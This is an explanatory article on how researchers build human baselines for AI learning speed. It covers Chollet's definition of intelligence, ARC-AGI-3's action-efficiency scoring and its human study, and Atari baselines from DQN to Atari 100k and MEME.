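# Human baselines for how quickly AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks

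## What it means to learn a new task as fast as a person

A human baseline is the human result against which researchers score an AI system's result on the same task. Older baselines mostly measured skill, such as whether a program could beat the world chess champion or how it compared with people at recognizing photographs. In a newer kind of test, researchers give the system an unfamiliar task and watch how quickly it becomes good at it, so the human baseline has to describe learning too. These researchers want to measure sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who plays a new card game decently after three hands is more sample-efficient than someone who needs thirty, even if the two end up equally good.

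### Skill and speed of learning

A benchmark that measures only final skill can give the same score to a system that needed ten games to learn and one that needed ten million. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) pointed out that developers can get a high score by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data, and that neither necessarily makes the system better at the next task. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores every game situation it has encountered with a good reply, and handles a new situation by using the reply for the nearest stored one. With unlimited play data, this is enough to master any video game. A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, which learned a restricted version of the team game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways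 to beat it reliably.

It is fairly safe to infer a person's ability to learn from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it within one lifetime of practice. The same inference can't be made about a strong chess program.

Whether an AI system learns as fast as a person also depends on whether speed is measured in time or in amount of practice. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), describes the board-game program AlphaZero as a much faster learner than human champions because it passed their level in days, while they had needed years. The book also lists sample efficiency as one of two important challenges on the way to general intelligence, because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of samples for every new task. Both statements are right, since a computer can play more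 games in a day than a champion plays in a lifetime, and AlphaZero needed less time than the champions but more games.

### Three speeds on one curve

Suppose two people, Ines and Karl, each play ten rounds of a puzzle game that nobody has explained to them. Each round is scored out of 100.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | 22 | 34 | 45 | 54 | 61 | 67 | 71 | 74 | 76 |
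| Karl | 50 | 53 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 |

Each row is a learning curve, which shows performance against amount of practice. A learning curve has a starting level (10 for Ines), a learning rate (how fast it rises), and usually a plateau where it levels off.

Ines's learning speed could mean her score after a fixed amount of practice, which is 54 after five rounds. It could also mean how much practice she needs to reach a fixed score, and she reaches 70 in eight rounds. A third measure is the slope of a straight line fitted through her ten scores, which is 7.4 points per round. The slope is the most sensitive of these figures to the choice of rounds, because her curve bends. A line through her first five rounds rises 11.1 points per round, while a line through her last five rises only 3.7.

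Another player, Karl, leads Ines by 60 to 54 after five rounds and reaches 60 a round before she does. Ines reaches 70 in round eight, but Karl hasn't reached it when play stops after round ten. His attempt is censored, meaning we know only that he needs more than ten rounds. His slope is 1.9, about a quarter of hers. Karl is therefore the faster learner if the test lasts five rounds or the threshold is 60, and Ines is faster if the threshold is 70 or the measure is slope. Slope also favors players with low first scores, because they have more room to improve. Ines had 90 points of room above her first score and Karl had 50, while a player who started at 95 could show hardly any slope.

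In practice, the model that scores highest may not be the one that improves fastest. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on twenty text games with strange hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each model played each game five or ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0 against 51.1 for Qwen 3.8 Max, but Qwen improved fastest over repeated plays, with a slope of 6.30 against 5.22 for Claude.

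### Chollet's definition

Karl's 50 in the first round came from somewhere. Perhaps he has spent years on puzzles of this type. Whatever a learner brings to a task from before, by upbringing, evolution or training, is prior knowledge, and it can make a slow learner look quick. Chollet's definition of intelligence is an attempt to charge for it. He defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, with respect to its prior knowledge, its experience, and the difficulty of generalizing from practice to the test. Each task contributes

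value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the range. Chollet weights each possible course of practice by its probability, so a learner who reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower.

He puts the last three quantities on a common scale, using the shortest computer program that would solve the task to the required standard. Call that program S, and write H(S) for its length and H(S | x) for the length of the shortest program that produces S with x already in hand. Then:

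- priors = [H(S) − H(S | the learner at the start)] ÷ H(S)
- experience = the sum, over every step of practice, of [H(S | the learner at that step) − H(S | the learner at that step and the new data)] ÷ H(S)
- generalization difficulty = H(S | the learner at the start and the shortest program that handles the practice perfectly) ÷ H(S)

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already has before practice. Experience is the relevant and new information that practice supplies. If a slow learner has to see a fact four times to remember it, all four times count as experience, but rounds that contain nothing new for a quick learner don't count. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after perfect performance in practice. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

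Suppose, using made-up values, that the bar was 60 points and that Karl cleared it in five rounds and Ines in six. Karl's years of puzzles supplied half of the solution, so his priors are 0.5. He had to see several rules more than once, so his experience is also 0.5. Ines has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.6. If the generalization difficulty is 0.3 for both, Ines scores 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or 0.43, and Karl scores 0.3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.30. (Strictly, Karl's richer priors should also reduce his generalization difficulty, which would lower his score further.) Ines therefore ranks higher under the definition, even though Karl cleared the bar sooner and with less experience.

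Nobody can run this calculation on a real person or model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, so he advises comparing only learners with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. People's priors include much that they don't notice, such as the expectation that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) called this knowledge developmental "start-up software" and credited it with much of the speed at which people learn.

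Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, but he did not present this as the only valid definition. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to such efficiency, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. That narrower claim is enough for anyone who only wants to know how fast a system learns.

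The formula averages over a range of tasks, and its result means nothing until someone chooses that range. By the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all methods, including human thinking, do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so that neutral choice can't rank learners. Humans are specialists too. They find the shortest tour through a few points on a map almost perfectly, but when the goal is the longest tour, they do worse than the crude rule of always heading for the farthest point. Any ranking of learners therefore depends on whose tasks are chosen. Chollet argues that the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can currently define and measure, and he calls a human frame of reference both necessary and legitimate.

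For Chollet, a fair comparison needs two sides that can learn the same tasks, start from similar priors and aim at the same fixed level of skill. He counts the side that needs less experience, on average, to reach that level as the more intelligent. This is a good argument for comparing AI systems with humans, but it leaves open which humans to use. In a single sentence, Chollet refers both to the tasks a typical human can learn and to the skill of a human expert, though a typical human is seldom an expert.

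### What an AI agent does in a turn

The AI in the comparison is now usually a language model acting as an agent. A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and it cannot play anything by itself. The software around it, called the harness, supplies observations, stores its notes and provides tools. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* summarizes this as agent = model + harness.

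The cycle that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent applies to a puzzle game with little change. The harness puts the instructions, the history so far and the current state of the game into one long text, the prompt. The model generates tokens, which may include private reasoning, and ends with a request for a move. The harness makes the move, adds the outcome to the prompt, and calls the model again. The cycle stops when the model writes a final reply instead of requesting a move.

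*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) describes a turn in a game the same way for people and models. The learner starts with some understanding of the game's objects, rules and goals, combines it with everything observed so far, and produces an action and a revised understanding. The researchers paid people to think aloud while playing unfamiliar games. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when the game responded differently.

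The player keeps her revised understanding in her head. The model's internal weights usually stay the same throughout the game, so whatever the agent has learned has to be in the text that the harness gives back to it. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens per call, limits the length of that text. Once the history exceeds this limit, the harness must either drop the oldest part or replace the history with something shorter, which is called compaction.

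These details can affect scores more than the differences between models do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a poor result on a set of wordless puzzle games to the harness, which deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped old history once the text passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% that way, and 38.3% with its reasoning kept and its history compacted. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a similar gap on games it keeps private. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together,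 and this applies to learning curves too.

### Three choices behind every baseline

Whoever builds a human baseline has to decide which people to test, how much practice they get, and what to count.

Whether an AI learns as fast as a person can depend on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. Li and colleagues instead report the scores of their best human players. On their games, the average peak score was 84.3 for the top player and 75.1 for the top five. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.1, which is higher than the top five but lower than the top player.

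Practice matters just as much. Karl beats Ines on a first run, which is a player's only attempt at a task they have never seen before, but Ines beats him by round ten.

Researchers can compare AI systems with people on actions (inputs that the task environment registers, such as moves or clicks), wall-clock time, tokens, or money. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate on-screen controls, agents in the most efficient modes typically needed no more steps than a person, but even the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares agents and people on office-type work, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions than human workers on tasks that both completed.

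Researchers compare how fast AI systems and people learn in three main ways. Some count the actions taken on first contact with a task. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), for example, a system learns as fast as a person if it completes a new game in no more actions than people needed on their first run. Others give people and AI systems the same number of attempts and compare their whole learning curves. A third group argues that learning speed should be measured by the time, tokens and money the learning uses.

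## The case for counting actions on first contact

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. ARC-AGI-3 is the Foundation's attempt to turn Chollet's definition of intelligence into a score. It uses the number of actions on a first run in place of the experience term in his formula.

### What an action stands for

Learning a new game takes data (the number of situations the player has to see), time and computing power. It also involves risk, since a wrong move can make the player lose a life or progress. *ARC-AGI-3* lists these four resources and uses one number, the action count, to represent them all. It calls this decision "opinionated" and gives three reasons for it.

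One reason to count actions is to penalize blind search. The Foundation had seen plenty of this in a trial of the first few games, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). StochasticGoose won the trial's competition for AI agents. It was a small neural network that learned during play to predict which actions would change the screen. In the game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned what was clickable. Across the competition it completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33. Recording only completed levels would hide this difference.

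The Foundation also argues that a player who takes fewer actions needs less data and runs less risk, because each action yields another observation and exposes the player to the game's dangers. Its third reason is that researchers can count actions, such as key presses, the same way for people and machines. They can't do this with tokens, because people don't process them.

These reasons apply more to data and risk than to time and computing power. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as actions, so an agent can spend an hour on a single move and add only one action to its total.

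A first-run count combines actions used for exploration, which means probing the game to find out how it works, with actions used for execution, which means carrying out a plan. Only the exploration actions measure learning directly. Suppose a level takes 12 actions for someone who already knows the rules. A newcomer who finishes it in 30 has used 18 to explore, and one who finishes it in 48 has used 36. The second player needed twice as much exploration, but the ratio of the totals is 0.63 rather than 0.5. If the level took 120 actions for someone who knew the rules, the same two players would finish in 138 and 156 actions, and the ratio would be 0.88. Long levels therefore make slow learners look better than they are. The Foundation estimates the smallest number of actions needed to solve each game, but it doesn't subtract that number when it calculates scores.

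An action count is also a coarser measure than Chollet's experience term, because it includes even the moves made walking back across a map the player already knows. It leaves out prior knowledge, which the Foundation tries to control for through the design of the games.

### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), mentions "hundreds" of environments (the Foundation's term for games), but the paper lists 135. Of these, 25 are public and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, and the Foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaking them. The remaining 55 are fully private and are used to score the prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different mechanics, so practice on the public set is of limited use.

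A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The possible inputs are five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, though a game may accept only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Players aren't told the rules or how to win. The prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest only explains how to reply.

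In the public game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object, changing the symbol along the way to make it match. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach certain heights. A newcomer has to work all of this out by pressing and clicking.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers used only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go."

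Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. This test applies the program-length idea in Chollet's definition.

Random search had easily beaten some of the trial games, so the Foundation tightened its checks. It ran players that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. Its general rule was that random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorials could exceed that rate, and a random player beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

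### The human study

The trial had also produced data from more than 1,200 people who played over 3,900 games online. The Foundation decided not to use these data for scoring because people might have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded run might not have been their first. It ran a controlled study instead.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public in weekly sessions at a testing center in San Francisco. The participants varied in age, education, income and job, but the Foundation did not try to match the makeup of any population. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to them. They received the same prompt as the AI systems and, like the systems, learned which actions were available.

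Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Participants earned a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and could restart the level they were on, but could not return to a level they had finished. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30 minutes. The Foundation counted only attempts of more than 30 actions. It also excluded the sessions of a few people who skipped quickly through games looking for easy ones, probably because they misunderstood the $5 bonus.

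The April 20, 2026 version of the paper has the fullest figures, with 486 participants making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The Foundation's post from six days earlier gives 458 participants, and ARC Prize put the number at approximately 500 in September. The posts don't explain these differences, which are too small to matter for the baseline. The paper's figures work out to about six attempts per person, but it also reports an average of about nine games per session. The rules for excluding short attempts and careless sessions may explain some of that gap.

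People played for 427.9 hours in total. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so at least half of the people who failed stopped long before the time limit.

About ten people tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them independently beat every level. The Foundation revised or dropped games that were too hard, and the final 135 games are about a third of the candidates.

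### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). The Foundation sets out the calculation in the paper and in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*:

- level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15, or 0 if the AI doesn't complete the level
- game score = the average of the level scores, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on
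- total score = the plain average of the game scores

The human baseline for a level is the upper median action count among people who completed it on their first run. The Foundation ranks these people from fewest actions to most and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. The baseline is therefore the third-lowest count whether four or five people finished. Because the Foundation does this separately for each level, the baseline for a whole game usually combines results from several people.

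Here is an example with five levels, in which the AI fails the last one.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (actions) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| AI (actions) | 10 | 25 | 40 | 40 | failed |
| Level score | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight × score | 1 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 7.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 46.9%. Of the 53.1 points the AI misses, 33.3 come from failing the last level, 15 from taking twice as many actions as the baseline on level 3, and 4.8 from taking slightly more actions than the baseline on level 2.

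The Foundation scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In vc33, an agent that takes 10% too many actions on level 6 wastes about five actions, which is more than a person needs to finish level 1. If the Foundation added up the actions for a game, the total would depend mostly on the long levels. The Foundation gives later levels more weight because they require more understanding, and because an agent can sometimes get through a tutorial by luck.

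The scoring has two caps, one for games and one for levels. The game cap limits a game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that finishes four levels out of five can get at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses. The level cap is meant to keep one freak result from dominating. Without it, if people need 20 actions on a level and an AI finds a loophole that takes two, the AI would score 100 on that level.

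The Foundation has published two versions of the level cap. The formula in the paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's text, however, gives 115% as the highest level score, and the documentation also caps the score after squaring. The example above follows the documentation, but both versions give the same result there because the AI never beats the baseline.

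The choice matters for very good systems because high scores on some levels can make up for low scores on others. Suppose an AI completes all five levels in the example and gets the maximum on the first four. Under the documentation's cap, it can take up to 59 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it can take up to 83. Either way, an AI can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although the Foundation has described a 100% score as meaning that it does.

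The Foundation limits AI systems, but not people, to five times the baseline number of actions on each level, because testing the strongest models costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### From the second-best player to the median

The baseline was stricter at launch in March 2026, when the Foundation used the second-best of about ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report on the launch, explains that leaving out the top player removed flukes, while the runner-up was still a realistic example of competent play. The score for each level was then capped at 1.0, so an AI got no extra credit for beating the baseline.

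Three weeks later the Foundation changed both rules after noticing two problems. By then people and programs had submitted nearly a million results on the public games. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice put the lowest action count out of reach. With the baseline set by the second-best player, one unlucky guess could dominate a player's score. Because of the cap, someone could also beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one, fall slightly short on that one, and end up below 100%.

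The Foundation moved the baseline to the median completer and raised the level cap to 115%. Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 18, 26, 31 and 45 actions. The change raises the baseline from 18 to 26, so an AI that takes 26 actions scores 100% instead of 48%.

The Foundation called the net effect marginal, at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That is small relative to human scores, but the leading models were then scoring below 1%. The Decoder reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and the April version of the paper gives it 0.50%.

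The new baseline is easier to defend as a description of a typical successful player. The old one described someone near the top of a group of ten, so adding or removing one talented or lucky participant could change it considerably. The new baseline is still noisy, because it is the median of only a handful of players who finished.

### Does squaring exaggerate the gap?

After the April change, LessWrong user momom2 objected to the rest of the formula in *momom2's shortform*, arguing that squaring penalizes below-human play for no reason and makes the score informative only for systems already close to the human level. The user also complained that the cap hides any performance above that level, so the result is nearly a yes-or-no verdict.

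The Foundation considers a plain ratio too generous. It would give 50% to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person, which the Foundation thinks doesn't distinguish clearly enough between near-human play and wasteful play. Squaring the ratio reduces that score to 25%. It also reduces the score of a system that needs ten times as many actions from 10% to 1%, which removes most of the reward for brute force. The concern about brute force was reasonable, given that StochasticGoose had won the preview with 12.58%.

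The Foundation also notes that its formula is modeled on success weighted by path length, a measure from robot navigation. This precedent supports using a ratio but not squaring it, because the robotics measure simply divides the shortest path by the path the robot took.

On a single level, squaring doesn't change which of two systems scores higher or the point at which an AI equals the baseline, but it makes the gap look larger. Without it, the AI in the example above would score 54% instead of 46.9%. Over several levels, squaring can also change the ranking, because it rewards uneven performance. Suppose that, on two equally weighted levels, one system needs 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on both, while another matches the baseline on one and needs three times as many actions on the other. They tie at 66.7% with plain ratios, but squaring gives the uneven system 55.6% and the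 steady one 44.4%. It's hard to see why a measure of learning speed should reward unevenness.

But the gap of early 2026 arose because models failed to complete levels, not because the scoring squares the ratio. Under the five-times limit, an AI that completes a level has used at most five times the baseline, so its plain ratio is at least 0.2 and therefore at most five times its square. A model that scored 0.50% with squaring would have scored at most 2.5% without it.

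The justification for the limit depends on squaring, though. The Foundation says that stopping a model at five times the baseline barely lowers its score. This is true with squaring, because a slower finish would have earned less than 4% for the level, but with plain ratios it could have earned almost 20%.

The objection is stronger about the human side of the comparison. The launch post reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that people solved every game, which the selection of games had guaranteed, while the AI figure is an RHAE score. The Decoder warned that the two were not on the same scale. Momom2 estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80% under the AI's scoring rules. The estimate is rough, since momom2 read it off the paper's charts with help from Claude, but the average must be below 100% because some participants failed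 levels, others were slower than the median, and the game cap prevents fast players from making up for them.

### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, the strongest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In May, the ARC Prize Foundation tested two newer models and reviewed 160 of their replays. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

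Scores rose quickly over the summer. In late July, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on its own and 100% inside an agent system NVIDIA had built around it.

In September, the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. The model's best score was 99.9%, in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. The Foundation compared people with the run at the highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

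The replays suggest how it managed this. Astra wrote a compact set of rules for each game in a shorthand it invented as it played. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. In one game, it wrote down a plan to lengthen one mechanism, shorten a second and then shorten the first. A player with a good model of the game can test an idea on paper without using any actions.

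The ARC Prize Foundation said that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. It thought that even an AI that solved a game would need many more actions than a person to explore it. The Foundation still expects this of brute-force methods, but the strongest models' results were closer to all or nothing. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually finished within the human range.

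The latest scores, from ARC Prize's *Results*, fit that description. The models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmark of static puzzles, are included for comparison.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.55% |
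| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

None of these models scored between 6% and 97% on ARC-AGI-3, although their scores on the older puzzles are spread much more evenly. But the top scores depend on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on this year's competition, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 81.2% in the plain harness the Foundation uses for all providers.

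Competition entries also fall in the middle. Entrants had to run their agents offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours, using a compressed open model on a single graphics processor. The agent tested its guesses about a game in short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. According to Faisal, the winning entry finished with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

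By the Foundation's measure, the best AI systems now learn these games with less experience than a typical person who completes them. RHAE can't show how much less because its score for each level is capped. A system gets the maximum when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and a system that uses half as many gets no more. The Foundation had to use the raw action counts to find Astra's 51.7%.

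The size of that lead also reflects the different incentives for people and models. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for using fewer actions, and they had 90 minutes for the whole session. If a player wasn't sure what a button did, pressing it was quicker than thinking about it. A model has reason to think first, because its score counts every press and ignores any reasoning beforehand. Some participants restarted a level after finding the solution so they could complete it more efficiently, but this usually made their sessions longer. Participants paid to use fewer actions might have set a lower baseline.

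People also use far fewer actions when they can play again. In the 2025 preview, some players replayed the same games until they had found the shortest possible solution to every level. The baseline excludes that improvement because it counts only the first run.

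## The case for equal practice and whole learning curves

Many researchers want comparisons of learning speed to measure improvement from one attempt to the next. They would give people and AI systems the same amount of practice on a task, record the score at every stage, and compare the two learning curves.

One of their reasons is that a player gets only one first run at a game, so a lucky or unlucky early guess can decide the result. The ARC Prize Foundation found this on a level where a blind choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. They also object that a first run measures learners near their starting ability, which depends heavily on prior knowledge. Karl's 50 in round one comes from years of puzzles, and nobody who saw only that round would expect Ines to pass him in round seven. Players in ARC-AGI-3 do learn from one level to the next, but they can't return to a level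 they have finished, so the score doesn't measure how much they would improve on a second attempt.

Researchers developed this view largely on Atari games, in response to a human baseline from 2015.

### One tester, two hours per game

In 2015, DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 home console. It takes in the pixels on the screen and learns by trial and error which joystick moves lead to more points. DeepMind's human baseline came from one professional games tester. According to *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), the tester practiced each game for two hours, and DeepMind averaged the scores from 20 games played afterwards.

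DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 924 hours at 60 frames a second, or more than 460 times the tester's practice. It also stored past frames and trained on each about eight more times. It reached a level comparable to the tester's on 29 of the 49 games, but DeepMind had limited only the tester to two hours of practice.

To compare games with very different point systems, DeepMind used what researchers now call the human-normalized score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

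- human-normalized score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the tester gets 100%. Subtracting the random score matters because players can score points in some games with almost any action. In Crazy Climber, random play earns about 10,780 points and the tester earned 35,829, so dividing by the tester's score without subtracting would give random play 30%.

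Researchers still use the tester's scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them as fixed references for 26 games, although some researchers have proposed using human world records instead. Each score is a single point on a learning curve, at about two hours of practice, so it doesn't show how quickly the tester reached it or whether the tester was still improving.

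### Frostbite

The cognitive scientists who credited people's fast learning to "start-up software" wanted to see that missing part of the curve. Their example in 2016 was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes while avoiding birds, bears and the water, and has to reach it before time runs out.

After 924 hours, the original DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's level. Later versions reached 83% and 96%. The learning curve for the version that reached 83% shows it at about 46% after 231 hours and 19% after 116 hours. After two hours, the amount of practice the tester had, it was below 3.5%. Random play gets about 1.5% on the same scale.

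Two of the scientists also played the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 points after five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. The other scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. The tester had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test, and the two scientists had chosen the game because DQN was bad at it.

Tsividis and colleagues, a group that included two of the same scientists, then ran a proper study. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned each person one game they had never played. They chose Frostbite and Venture because people outscored an improved DQN on them, even after its full training, and Amidar and Stargunner because the DQN outscored people. Frostbite had 71 players and the others had 18 or 19 each. The researchers told players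 only that they could use the arrow keys and the spacebar. Players had to play for at least 15 minutes and received $2, plus up to $2 more depending on their scores.

The researchers plotted the human curves against the program's scores after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. People beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the program's 46-hour and 115-hour scores in all four games. They reached the tester's level within the 15 minutes in three games, and in Amidar they had made substantial progress toward it.

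These results also show how little a first attempt can reveal. The 71 newcomers averaged 356 points in their first game of Frostbite, about 7% on the human-normalized scale. A study that stopped there would have rated people as very poor at a game they learned in 15 minutes.

The human curves look somewhat steeper than they should, though, because each point is a player's best score so far, so a player kept the score from one lucky game for the rest of the session. The tester's score was an average. This difference can't explain a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours, but it could easily explain why some of the people appeared to match the tester.

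Tsividis and colleagues called their own comparison at 46 and 115 hours unfair because people arrive with a working visual system and the program has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how quickly people and the program were improving when their scores were equal. Applied to Ines and Karl, this would mean comparing them when both are in the mid-50s. Ines gains seven points in her next round from there, and Karl gains two. Matching scores in this way removes the advantage of a high starting level, but it needs a stretch of the curve that both sides pass through. In Venture, people passed the program's scores so quickly that there was nothing to match. (The study also included experiments with blurred graphics and the game's manual, which concern prior knowledge.)

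### Two hours or 78 billion frames

In 2019, reinforcement learning researchers introduced Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits programs to roughly as much play as the tester had. It allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. The program repeats every action for four frames, so 100,000 steps is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play.

The table shows the scores of one recent method, from *NASDAQ* (2026), after that much practice. The human-normalized scores are calculated from the other three columns.

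| Game | Random play | Tester | NASDAQ | Human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,183 | 14% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 17 | 53% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 676 | 87% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 75 | 624% |

The program lost to the tester in three of the four games, but its Boxing score alone raises the average to 195%. Alien remains hard for programs on this budget. The best result in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) is 1,204.5, about 15% of the way from random play to the tester's score.

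Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, distinguish between measuring performance after a fixed amount of practice, as Atari 100k does, and measuring the practice needed to reach a fixed target. They chose a fixed target because a tight limit on practice encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore. In some games a program may not find a single reward in Atari 100k's two hours, so the benchmark can't distinguish a program that would need ten hours from one that would never succeed.

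Kapturowski and colleagues aimed to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari set. Agent57, an earlier DeepMind program, was the first to do this and needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. MEME, the program from Kapturowski's team, needed 390 million frames, or about 75 days. The reduction in frames ranged from ninefold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

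Part of the improvement came from learning more from the same play. Agent57 had 32 strategies that differed in how much they valued exploring over scoring, and it trained each one only on the play that strategy had produced. MEME trained all 32 on all of the play. Even so, 75 days of play is about 900 times as long as the tester practiced.

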